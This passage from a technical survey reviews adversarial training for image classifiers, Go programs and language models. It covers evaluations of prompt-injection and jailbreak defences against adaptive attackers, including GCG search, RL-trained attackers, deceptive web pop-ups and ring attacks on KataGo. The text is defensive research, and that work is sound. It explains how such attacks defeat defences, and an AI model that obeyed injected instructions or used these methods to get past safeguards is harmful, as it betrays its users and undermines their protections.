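Nasr and colleagues compare their results for the three trained defences with the history of image classifiers. There, they write, training on precomputed or weak perturbations failed, and only training that optimised the perturbations as the model learned gave meaningful robustness, against the kinds of attack used in the optimisation. The parallel is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. A test would need two otherwise identical language models, one trained on a fixed set of attacks and the other on attacks recomputed as it learned, both facing the same attacker. Later studies do train on newly generated attacks. Among the twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study, those that involved no training on attacks failed about as often as those that did, and so did the one with a minimax objective. The results show that training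 on fixed attacks was not enough, but not how much searching for new attacks during training would have helped.

Circuit Breakers also doesn't fit well as an example of training against existing attacks. Zou and colleagues present it as an alternative to adversarial training, and they train on harmful answers. It may have failed because a model can reach a harmful answer through internal states that the training examples didn't cover. Training on a fixed set of outputs would then have the same weakness as training on a fixed set of inputs. Nobody has confirmed this for these attacks, since Nasr and colleagues report only whether the attacks succeeded.

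Meta-SecAlign's training carried over to new topics, tasks and positions, and in part to a new kind of attack. Chen and colleagues trained the model on general instructions without any agent tasks, yet the attack success rate on InjecAgent fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. In training, they planted instructions only at the start or end of the data, but in a test with 2 to 10 instructions scattered through the middle of news articles, the success rate still fell from 52.9% to 0.0%. The training also gave some protection against GCG, which succeeded 98.1% of the time on the original model and 47.1% on the trained one. On a smaller model, GCG's success rate fell from 87.0% to 20.7%.

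That kind of generalisation helps when new attacks resemble earlier ones. Nasr and colleagues object that security can't depend on it, because attackers deliberately look for inputs unlike those in the training data. Chen and colleagues now largely agree. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they cite the search-based attacks and state that their model, like existing defences, "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". They call their work a first step and suggest training against stronger attacks next. *SecAlign* had already suggested in 2024 that developers could optimise the injections against the model at every fine-tuning step, which would turn the method into adversarial training.

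Readers also can't use the twelve success rates to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each developer's own benchmark and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. For StruQ, success meant getting the model to output a set phrase, which is easier than making an agent send an email and then carry on with its task. The budgets were generous, although the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of defence. With Spotlighting, the search succeeded in 99% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't show it. They also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any outside data. Most of the attacks they selected could not succeed against such a system, but it can handle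 only tasks whose steps don't depend on what the agent reads.

### Adaptive benchmarks from 2026

Newer models still look much safer in static tests than in adaptive ones. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the earlier responses and could change its approach, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first message and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

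Part of that rise may come from having 15 chances. If every message had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing would still succeed about 14% of the time. The rates are far below those Nasr and colleagues reported, but these attackers had 15 messages instead of hundreds of queries. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single automated attacker can miss more than half of the attacks that several would find together.

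The weaknesses also differed by model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates (8.3% and 11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Each scenario had few runs, so the uncertainty is large (36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4), but the two ranges don't overlap. Attacks that had worked on one of these models would have been a poor guide to the other's weaknesses.

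Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents that browse websites by looking at screenshots. They built 360 pages with deceptive pop-ups whose harmful destination is not visible on screen, and let an attacking model revise each page up to ten times for each defence. The revised attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Most of this success did not depend on adapting, because the original pages already succeeded 89% to 92% of the time with no defence and nearly as often with most of the defences. Several of these defences had stopped almost all the pop-ups in an older benchmark, where the text states the harmful request openly, so a new set of fixed pages was enough to expose their weakness.

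Adapting the attack clearly raised its success rate against the defences that had stopped many of the fixed pages. Among agents that click by screen position, the rate rose from 24.3% to 78.3% against SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots; from 60.9% to 88.3% against DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task; and from 36.9% to 69.8% against a set of worked examples in the prompt. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pages had come from a measure of how visually complex the image was, so it had been reacting to how the pages looked and not to the deception.

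Zhang and colleagues then retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages. The attacks' success rate on those pages fell from 91.5% to 0% against agents that click by position, and from 87.0% to 0% against agents that also read the page's code. But when they replaced the deceptive pop-ups with legitimate notices, the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% and 76.7% of pages, up from 1.1%. It had learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks, which is enough to get a perfect score on a fixed test set where every pop-up is an attack.

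## Can language models be trained against a search for new attacks?

Twelve published defences failed, but this does not show how much it would help to search for new attacks while training a language model. PGD training made image classifiers more robust, but only against the kind of change it searched over. It depends on a defined threat set, an inner search that finds strong attacks and uses little compute, and a reliable way to tell whether an attack worked. Language model developers need substitutes for all three.

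### What text lacks

Adversarial training for images only has to keep a network's answer the same within a small region around each input. A user can send a chat model any text, so *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial training for chat models as restricting what the model may write, whatever the prompt.

Success is also harder to measure than it is with images, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of phrases, including "I apologize", "illegal" and "Hello!". This rule would count a paragraph of nonsense as a successful attack and harmful instructions containing the word "illegal" as a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues found that this kind of phrase matching agreed with human judges 70%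 of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 93% for a classifier they trained to judge answers. Judging errors can do more damage in training than in testing, because a search keeps whatever scores well, including texts wrongly judged to be successful attacks.

The largest gap is in computation. GCG, introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), needs 256,000 evaluations of the model to find a single string, whereas Mądry and colleagues used 7 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10. The text search takes tens of thousands of times as many steps, but this comparison gives only an order of magnitude, because a gradient step takes more computation than an evaluation and the models differ greatly in size.

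Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a short training run of 500 updates, with 8 new attacks for each, would need over 1,300 processor-hours just to find the 4,000 attacks.

### Refreshing the attacks at every update

Mazeika and colleagues avoid most of this cost by not starting each search from scratch. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacks. Each attack $x$ has a target string $t$, which GCG tries to make the model write. For every update, the developer draws 8 attacks from the pool, improves each with 5 GCG steps against the current model, and then adjusts the model to lower

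$$-\ln\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\ln p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x),$$

together with an ordinary loss on chat data. The loss above falls as the model becomes less likely to write the target and more likely to write a fixed refusal. After every 50 updates, the developer resets a fifth of the pool at random to keep the attacks varied. Szegedy and colleagues had kept a similar pool of adversarial images in 2013.

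With these settings, an attack gets about 11 search steps between resets and lasts for about five of those periods, or roughly 55 steps on average. A full GCG attack uses 500. The search is therefore fairly weak, but it targets the current version of the model as training changes it. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

The resulting model, R2D2, did very well against GCG, the attack it had trained on. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 chat models, the most robust of the others that Mazeika and colleagues tested. Averaged over all attacks, however, both Llama models did better than R2D2. Every attack succeeded less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr, a similar model without this training, but the difference was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as TAP and the similar PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers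 may need to train against several different kinds of attack.

Their model also scored 6.0 on a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary chat model built on the same base. They contrast R2D2 with the 2023 work on baseline defences, where training on a static set of harmful prompts had not succeeded. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the contrast doesn't show how much of R2D2's robustness comes from refreshing the attacks.

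### Searching the model's internal numbers

Developers can also use gradients to search for attacks in a model's word vectors, or embeddings, as researchers had already done for question-answering models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that running PGD on embeddings is a fast replacement for the computationally intensive search for strong jailbreak prompts.

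Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that perturbing embeddings takes orders of magnitude less computation than searching for attacks in text. Their method combines a loss on perturbed embeddings of harmful requests with an ordinary loss that keeps the model useful. They report that robustness to these perturbations can carry over to text attacks.

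Training a language model on small shifts to its word embeddings isn't guaranteed to protect it against word swaps. Suppose the embeddings of two words are a distance of 1 apart, and training covers shifts of up to 0.1. A user can swap one word for the other, but that swap is outside the threat set, and the perturbed points near the two words don't correspond to anything a user can type. If the training also protects against swaps, it does so because the model generalises, which developers have to test.

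Latent adversarial training perturbs the numbers further inside the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into an early part $f_\theta$, which turns text into internal activations, and a later part $g_\theta$, which turns the activations into an answer. For a prompt $x_i$ with a harmless answer $y_i$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$, PGD looks for the shift $\delta_i$ of limited length that makes the harmful answer most likely. Training then minimises

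$$\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Searching over activations is appealing for the same reason as Circuit Breakers. Prompts with very different wording may produce similar activations, so one small region could represent many attacks. The method may also share Circuit Breakers' weakness, since an attacker may reach activations far from any that the search tried.

### Matching activations without a search

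Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, also train on internal activations but do not search for attacks during training. They use fixed pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean request and a "wrapped" version with an injection or a jailbreak. Both prompts end with the same few markers, usually about six word fragments, just before the model begins its answer. Let $h(p)[\ell,t]$ be the activations for prompt $p$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Training minimises

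$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{orig}}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

over those shared positions. The model in training thus learns to begin its answer to the wrapped prompt from nearly the same internal state in which the original model would answer the clean one. A similar loss on harmless prompts helps to preserve ordinary behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested the result by training a separate attacking model against each defended model with reinforcement learning. They counted an injection attack as successful if any of eight attempts worked, and a jailbreak as successful if any of 40 did. The table shows attack success rates after activation consistency training.

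| Model | Injection, fixed attacks | Injection, trained attacker | Jailbreak, fixed attacks | Jailbreak, trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96% to 100% | 11.2% | 33% |

Without the defence, the trained attackers succeeded in at least 88% of cases on every model. The defence against injections mostly failed. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate rose from 0.7% for the fixed attacks to 59.3% for the trained attackers, which had eight attempts. Eight independent attempts at a 0.7% success rate would produce at least one success only about 5% of the time, so the extra attempts explain little of the rise.

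Against jailbreaks, by contrast, training on about 100 fixed pairs per model held up well on four of the five models, an exception to the pattern of earlier defences. The method resembles the penalty on inconsistent answers that Yang and colleagues used for rotated images, where training on random rotations with the penalty worked better than training with a search but no penalty. In both cases, the results depended on how the developer trained on the altered inputs as well as how they were chosen.

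The jailbreak result may be partly due to a weaker test, since the jailbreak attackers made only about 1,800 attempts during their training, compared with about 19,200 for the injection attackers. The tasks also differ. A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing a whole class of answers, but the injected instructions in this test were only to begin the answer with "Hacked!", which is harmless in itself, so the model has to distinguish instructions by their source to resist them.

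Shah and colleagues compared this method with answer training, which trains the model to reproduce the original model's full answers to the clean prompts. Tests with fixed attacks sometimes ranked the two methods wrongly. On GPT-OSS-20B, answer training did better against the fixed injections (27.6% attack success) but worse against the trained attacker (57.4%). On Qwen3-8B with answer training, the fixed injections succeeded in 2.5% of cases and the trained attacker in 94.4%.

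They also replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that concluded it was fine to comply. After activation training, every model still refused at least 98% of these requests, but most models with answer training lost their robustness. An attacker who can modify the model can defeat the defence more easily. On Qwen3-8B, Shah and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that accounted for much of the defence, and subtracting it strongly enough made the model comply with most jailbreaks. They did not test attackers who use the model's gradients. Jailbreak training also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a broad set of exam questions from 80.3% to 75.0%.

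### Training an attacker to write the examples

A developer can also use a trained attacker to supply the training data. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this, after first measuring how well existing defences work. For each defence on Qwen3-4B, the paper compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged over the defences, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

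These two averages come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases, but ran the adaptive ones, which take much more compute, on only 40. They chose those 40 because at least one fixed template already worked on the undefended model, so part of the rise may come from the choice of cases. Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases is safer. The table does this for Qwen3-4B, with success rates averaged over the attacks, and includes He and colleagues' own defence, RETA.

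| Defence | Fixed attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard stopped nine-tenths of the fixed attacks that worked on the undefended model but none of the adaptive ones. Meta-SecAlign stopped about three-fifths of the adaptive attacks.

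He and colleagues show how adding generated attacks to the training data can fail. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against Qwen3-4B and added its successful injections to a set of fixed ones, each paired with a safe response. Once the attacker found a wording that worked, it kept producing close variants, so its injections became concentrated on two templates. Training on them made the model more vulnerable to one family of unseen attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Genetic Search, an adaptive attack that repeatedly rewrites its best attempts, still succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5% before training.

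The average over five families of fixed attacks, all of which He and colleagues call unseen, fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But two of those families share their names with templates the attacker had concentrated on, so some of the drop probably comes from training on similar attacks.

RETA therefore rewards the attacker for variety as well as success. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. Another model scores from 1 to 5 how well a dictionary of 32 known strategies explains it. An injection that scores 5 gets no variety reward, and one that scores 2 gets 0.75 out of a possible 1. RETA rebuilds the dictionary every 50 steps so that a strategy no longer gets a variety reward once it is familiar.

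The defender trains on the successful injections. Before each action, it must reason about whether the action follows from the user's request. It earns rewards for ignoring the injection, completing the user's task and reasoning properly. Rewarding task completion matters because an agent could otherwise reduce the attack success rate to zero by abandoning every task.

He and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. When the defender trained only on fixed templates, Genetic Search succeeded in 50.0% of cases. The success rate was 17.5% with generated attacks and 7.5% (3 of 40 cases) with the full method. This is close to the experiment that the study of twelve defences lacked, and it favours generated attacks over fixed templates.

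RETA's attacker searches against a frozen, undefended model, and the defender then trains on the collected attacks. This attack set is large and varied but fixed, so the method is still not adversarial training in the sense used for images. The gain over templates therefore comes from how the developers generated the attacks, and the experiment doesn't measure what recomputing them against the improving defender would add.

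The evidence for the variety reward is weaker. He and colleagues trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it on an attack absent from that phase. The test attack's success rate rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last without the reward, and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The reward reversed the trend, but the two runs started 30 percentage points apart and ended only 5 points apart.

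The adaptive attacks also seem to fall well short of the worst case. When the model had no defence, at least one fixed template worked on each of the 40 cases, yet Genetic Search succeeded in only 57.5% of them. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in all of its AgentDojo cases against an undefended Llama model. The low attack success rates against RETA may therefore rise under a stronger attacker. The defended agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, close to the undefended 61.9%. Under adaptive attack it completed 55.8%, compared with 69.2% for Meta-SecAlign. In some failures, the agent correctly identified the injected instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway.

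### Do rounds of repair amount to a search?

Developers can also repeat a cycle in which an attacker finds weaknesses in the current model, the developers repair them, and the attacker searches the repaired model for more. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was using reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser, and retraining the agent on the attacks that worked. It added that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Google described a similar cycle of automated attacks and fine-tuning for Gemini earlier that year. If a company tests a repaired model only on the attacks that prompted the repair, it is running a static evaluation.

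The game of Go offers a cleaner test of such loops than text does, because its rules define every move an attacker can make and each game has a clear winner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo plays far better than any human, yet earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games by luring it into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the ring. The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it.

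KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions based on this attack. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against later versions. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of these attackers to the training, and the researchers trained another attacker that beat the May 2024 version.

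They also ran their own loop for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker. The attacker then trained against the updated KataGo. In the table, "look-ahead" is the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level when it examines about 64 or more. The last column compares the attacker's total training computation with KataGo's.

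| Defended program | Attacker | Look-ahead | Attacker's wins | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New type of attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the loop, trained once more | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |

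After nine rounds, the program beat every attacker it had trained against, usually losing only a few games in a hundred. New attackers still beat it, mostly with further variants of the ring attack that differ in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. These differences seem minor to a person, and the same simple defence works against every variant. Tseng and colleagues also rebuilt the program with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and a ring attack beat that version in 78% of games.

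The rounds made attacks harder. Against the repaired program, the separately trained attacker won 81% of games at a look-ahead of 512 but only 4% at 4,096, where the original attack had won 97% against the unrepaired program. The repaired program also became a weaker player, and the original program beat it in 66% of their games.

In one sense, these rounds are a search, because each new attacker trains against the program as it currently stands. They differ from PGD training mainly in number, since PGD training on images runs millions of searches and the Go loop ran nine. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to withstand them, so running many more rounds would have required a great deal of computation. The theoretical learner that discards half of its possible settings after each successful attack needs few rounds, but KataGo seems to have learned much less from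 each attack.

Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, because defending against any fixed attack took little compute. They suggest latent adversarial training as one way to find attacks faster. The results for language models are consistent with this view, since R2D2 did less well against unfamiliar kinds of attack and RETA gained most from generating its own. But developers of language models have nothing like the rules of Go from which to work out what a complete collection should contain, and despite minimax training, Data Sentinel's detector had already failed against attacks that its search never produced.

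All the Go attackers trained against a frozen copy of the program. Tseng and colleagues note that a defender could instead keep updating the program while an attacker is learning to exploit it. The operator of an online service could do this because attackers have to send their attempts through the service. A developer who has released a model's parameters can't, since anyone can attack a private copy for as long as they like.

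## When is training on known or random perturbations enough?

Most altered inputs come from ordinary causes rather than attackers, such as rain on a camera lens, dust on a scan or a mistyped word. Nobody chose these changes to do the model the most harm, so the relevant measure is the average loss over them, which data augmentation minimises directly. Training on known or random perturbations can also help against attackers who search for harmful changes, but under narrower conditions.

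### Weather, blur and noise

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, the usual test of robustness to accidental image damage, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They altered the ImageNet test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths, and asked developers not to train on these 15. The main score divides a network's error rate on each kind of damage by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and averages the ratios, so lower is better.

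In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks and colleagues used random augmentation to reduce a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 53.6%. They mixed randomly altered copies of each image, and also passed images through another network whose internal values they had distorted at random. In *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust against Diverse Image Corruptions* (2020), Evgenia Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of a tuned strength, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39% to 49%. Training against noise that a second network had optimised to be harmful added only about two more percentage points.

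Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had found that training on one distortion helped much less with others. They trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday classes and compared them with people in a laboratory. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise.

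Training on many types of image didn't make networks robust to a kind of noise they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight types of image each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on all eight types, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got above 70%.

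The strength of the training noise may explain part of the disagreement. Rusak and colleagues chose the strength carefully, whereas Geirhos and colleagues drew it evenly from all their test levels, which for salt-and-pepper noise went up to 95% of the pixels. An average over 15 kinds of damage can also hide lower accuracy on some of them. Dong Yin and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), found that Gaussian augmentation improved accuracy under noise and blur but lowered it under fog and low contrast. Adversarial training on pixel changes had the same drawback, so switching to it would not help a developer worried about fog, who would do better to train on fog.

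### Getting most perturbations right

If perturbations arise by chance, a developer may accept errors on a few of them. Robey and colleagues call a network probabilistically robust on an input if it errs on no more than the tolerated share $\rho$ of perturbations. To train for this, they draw perturbations at random from a distribution $r$ and minimise the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of them. Finance uses the same quantity, conditional value at risk, to measure the losses of a portfolio in its worst years:

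$$\min_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\max\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha,\;0\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\alpha$ is the loss threshold that separates the worst fraction $\rho$ of draws from the rest. Suppose 95 of 100 draws have a loss of 0.01 and the other five have a loss of 2. The average over all draws is 0.11, but with $\rho=5\%$ the training loss is 2, because it averages only the five worst draws.

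Robey and colleagues compared this with other training methods on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise of up to 8 levels per colour value. The fourth column gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random noise | 99% of perturbations right | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
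| Augmentation | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Worst share of random draws | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

The third method is clearly the best for a user who faces only random noise, but it provides no useful protection against an attacker. Compared with PGD training, the share of images on which it meets the 99% standard is six percentage points higher, and its accuracy on unaltered images is nine points higher. Plain augmentation made almost no difference here, so it isn't always the best choice even when there is no attacker.

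The third method resembles worst-of-10 training on rotations, since both sample perturbations at random and favour those with high loss. That was enough to find many of the worst cases when there were three dimensions to search, but with 3,072 it finds only the worst of the random samples.

PGD training can protect a network against random noise less well than data augmentation does. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a PGD-trained network met the 99% standard on 83.82% of images, compared with 89.92% for a network trained with augmentation. On MNIST, PGD training did better than augmentation by about one percentage point.

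Robey and colleagues also proved that requiring robustness can sacrifice very little accuracy if a few errors are tolerated. They considered two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions in $d$ dimensions, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the best linear classifier's extra error from requiring robustness shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$. With zero tolerance, it need not shrink at all. In high dimensions a random perturbation hardly moves an input toward the boundary, so noise is easy to withstand and therefore a poor test of security.

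### A majority vote over random noise

Randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, gives a guarantee even against attackers who search for harmful perturbations. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter trained the network with ordinary augmentation, using Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as in the vote. Without this augmentation, the network would misclassify many of the noisy copies.

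The guarantee is easiest to derive with two classes. Suppose the network classifies a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$ correctly. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to $x$ moves the whole cloud of copies by $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with all the errors on the far side. To leave a share $p$ of a Gaussian cloud on the near side, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre. This distance is the certified radius $R$. If the attacker moves the centre by less than $R$, more than half of the cloud stays on the near side and the vote doesn't change.

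With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and $R$ is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the share of right answers to 75% at worst. This holds even if the attacker knows the network completely and can search for as long as they like. They can easily find a perturbation that fools the network on one noisy copy, but the developer draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the perturbation.

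Sampling limits the radius the developer can prove. If the network gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\,\sigma$. A linear classifier would get the same radius even if its boundary were $10\,\sigma$ away. Larger noise allows a larger radius, but the network then has to recognise noisier images.

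On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against perturbations of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5. Hadi Salman and colleagues then added a search to training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They ran PGD against the average output over several noisy copies of each image, and trained the network on the attacked images with noise added. This raised certified accuracy at the same radius to 56% on ImageNet, and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. The certificate doesn't depend on how well the search worked, because the developer still computes it by counting votes.

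A later method needed no search. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures, so it could clean up each noisy copy before classification. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose to 71%. They used much larger models than the 2019 experiments did, so the figures don't show that denoising is better than adversarial training at equal size.

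### Random alterations inside adversarial training

Developers can also combine random alterations with a search. For several years this seemed to bring little. Three teams had found that adversarial training gained nothing from augmentation beyond the usual randomly shifted crops. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, showed that it does help if the developer also averages the network's parameters over the course of training:

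$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

After each update, the average $\theta'$ moves slightly toward the current parameters $\theta$. The developer tests with $\theta'$, which reflects roughly the last thousand updates when $\tau=0.999$.

The average behaves much like a vote among recent versions of the network, which helps when the versions are equally good but make different mistakes. In ordinary adversarial training, robust overfitting undermines this benefit by making later versions worse. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, prevented the decline. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from a single run with CutMix. All had about the same robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each version got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right.

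With averaging, a medium-sized network reached 49.74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, 54.44% with shifted crops and 57.50% with CutMix. For the largest network, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by about two points in both networks. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose by only half a point. Rebuffi and colleagues expected this because SVHN photographs often contain several digits, which makes them unsuited to CutMix.

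Much of the later progress came from generated images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Sven Gowal and colleagues trained image generators on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, added the generated images to adversarial training, and reached 66.10%. Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with a better generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images to reach their 73.71%.

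Images from a generator can improve robustness even when the generator was trained only on the original training set. A network can memorise attacks on 50,000 images far more easily than attacks on millions, and each new image adds another place to search for weaknesses. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic images, drawn from a simple Gaussian model of the data, improved robustness. These images don't replace the search for attacks, which the developer still runs on each one during training.

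### Responding to the first example of a jailbreak

A company that runs a language model as an online service can watch for new jailbreaks and block each one soon after it appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a developer can learn from one example. The study used six published jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by a separate guard model that reads every prompt and blocks suspicious ones.

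For each strategy, the researchers gave the defender a single successful prompt. Another language model described the strategy behind it and wrote about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained the guard on these imitations and on harmless prompts. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new prompts that used the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants the defender hadn't seen, such as the same trick with a different code. The guard refused hardly any more harmless prompts than before.

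Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the guard on the observed prompts alone, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. Filters built from text patterns worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants.

This is data augmentation from a list of known attacks, and it generalised well. But the evaluation was static. Peng and colleagues wrote the variants in advance and did not attack the retrained guard, and they warn that attackers who know the method may learn to exploit it.

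How well the approach works depends on how quickly the developer blocks new attacks compared with how quickly attackers find them. If attackers take 30 days to find a new strategy and the developer takes one day to notice and block it, the model is open to attack about one day in 31. If attackers need only one day, it is open half the time.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic attacks

A developer can also prepare for jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that does this for Claude, Anthropic's language model. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and a second checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it midway.

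The training data starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes questions and answers on both permitted and forbidden subjects. Automated tools translate them, rephrase them or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and a language model invents more attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The result is a very large but fixed set of attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that altering the data in more ways generally made the classifiers better at detecting attacks.

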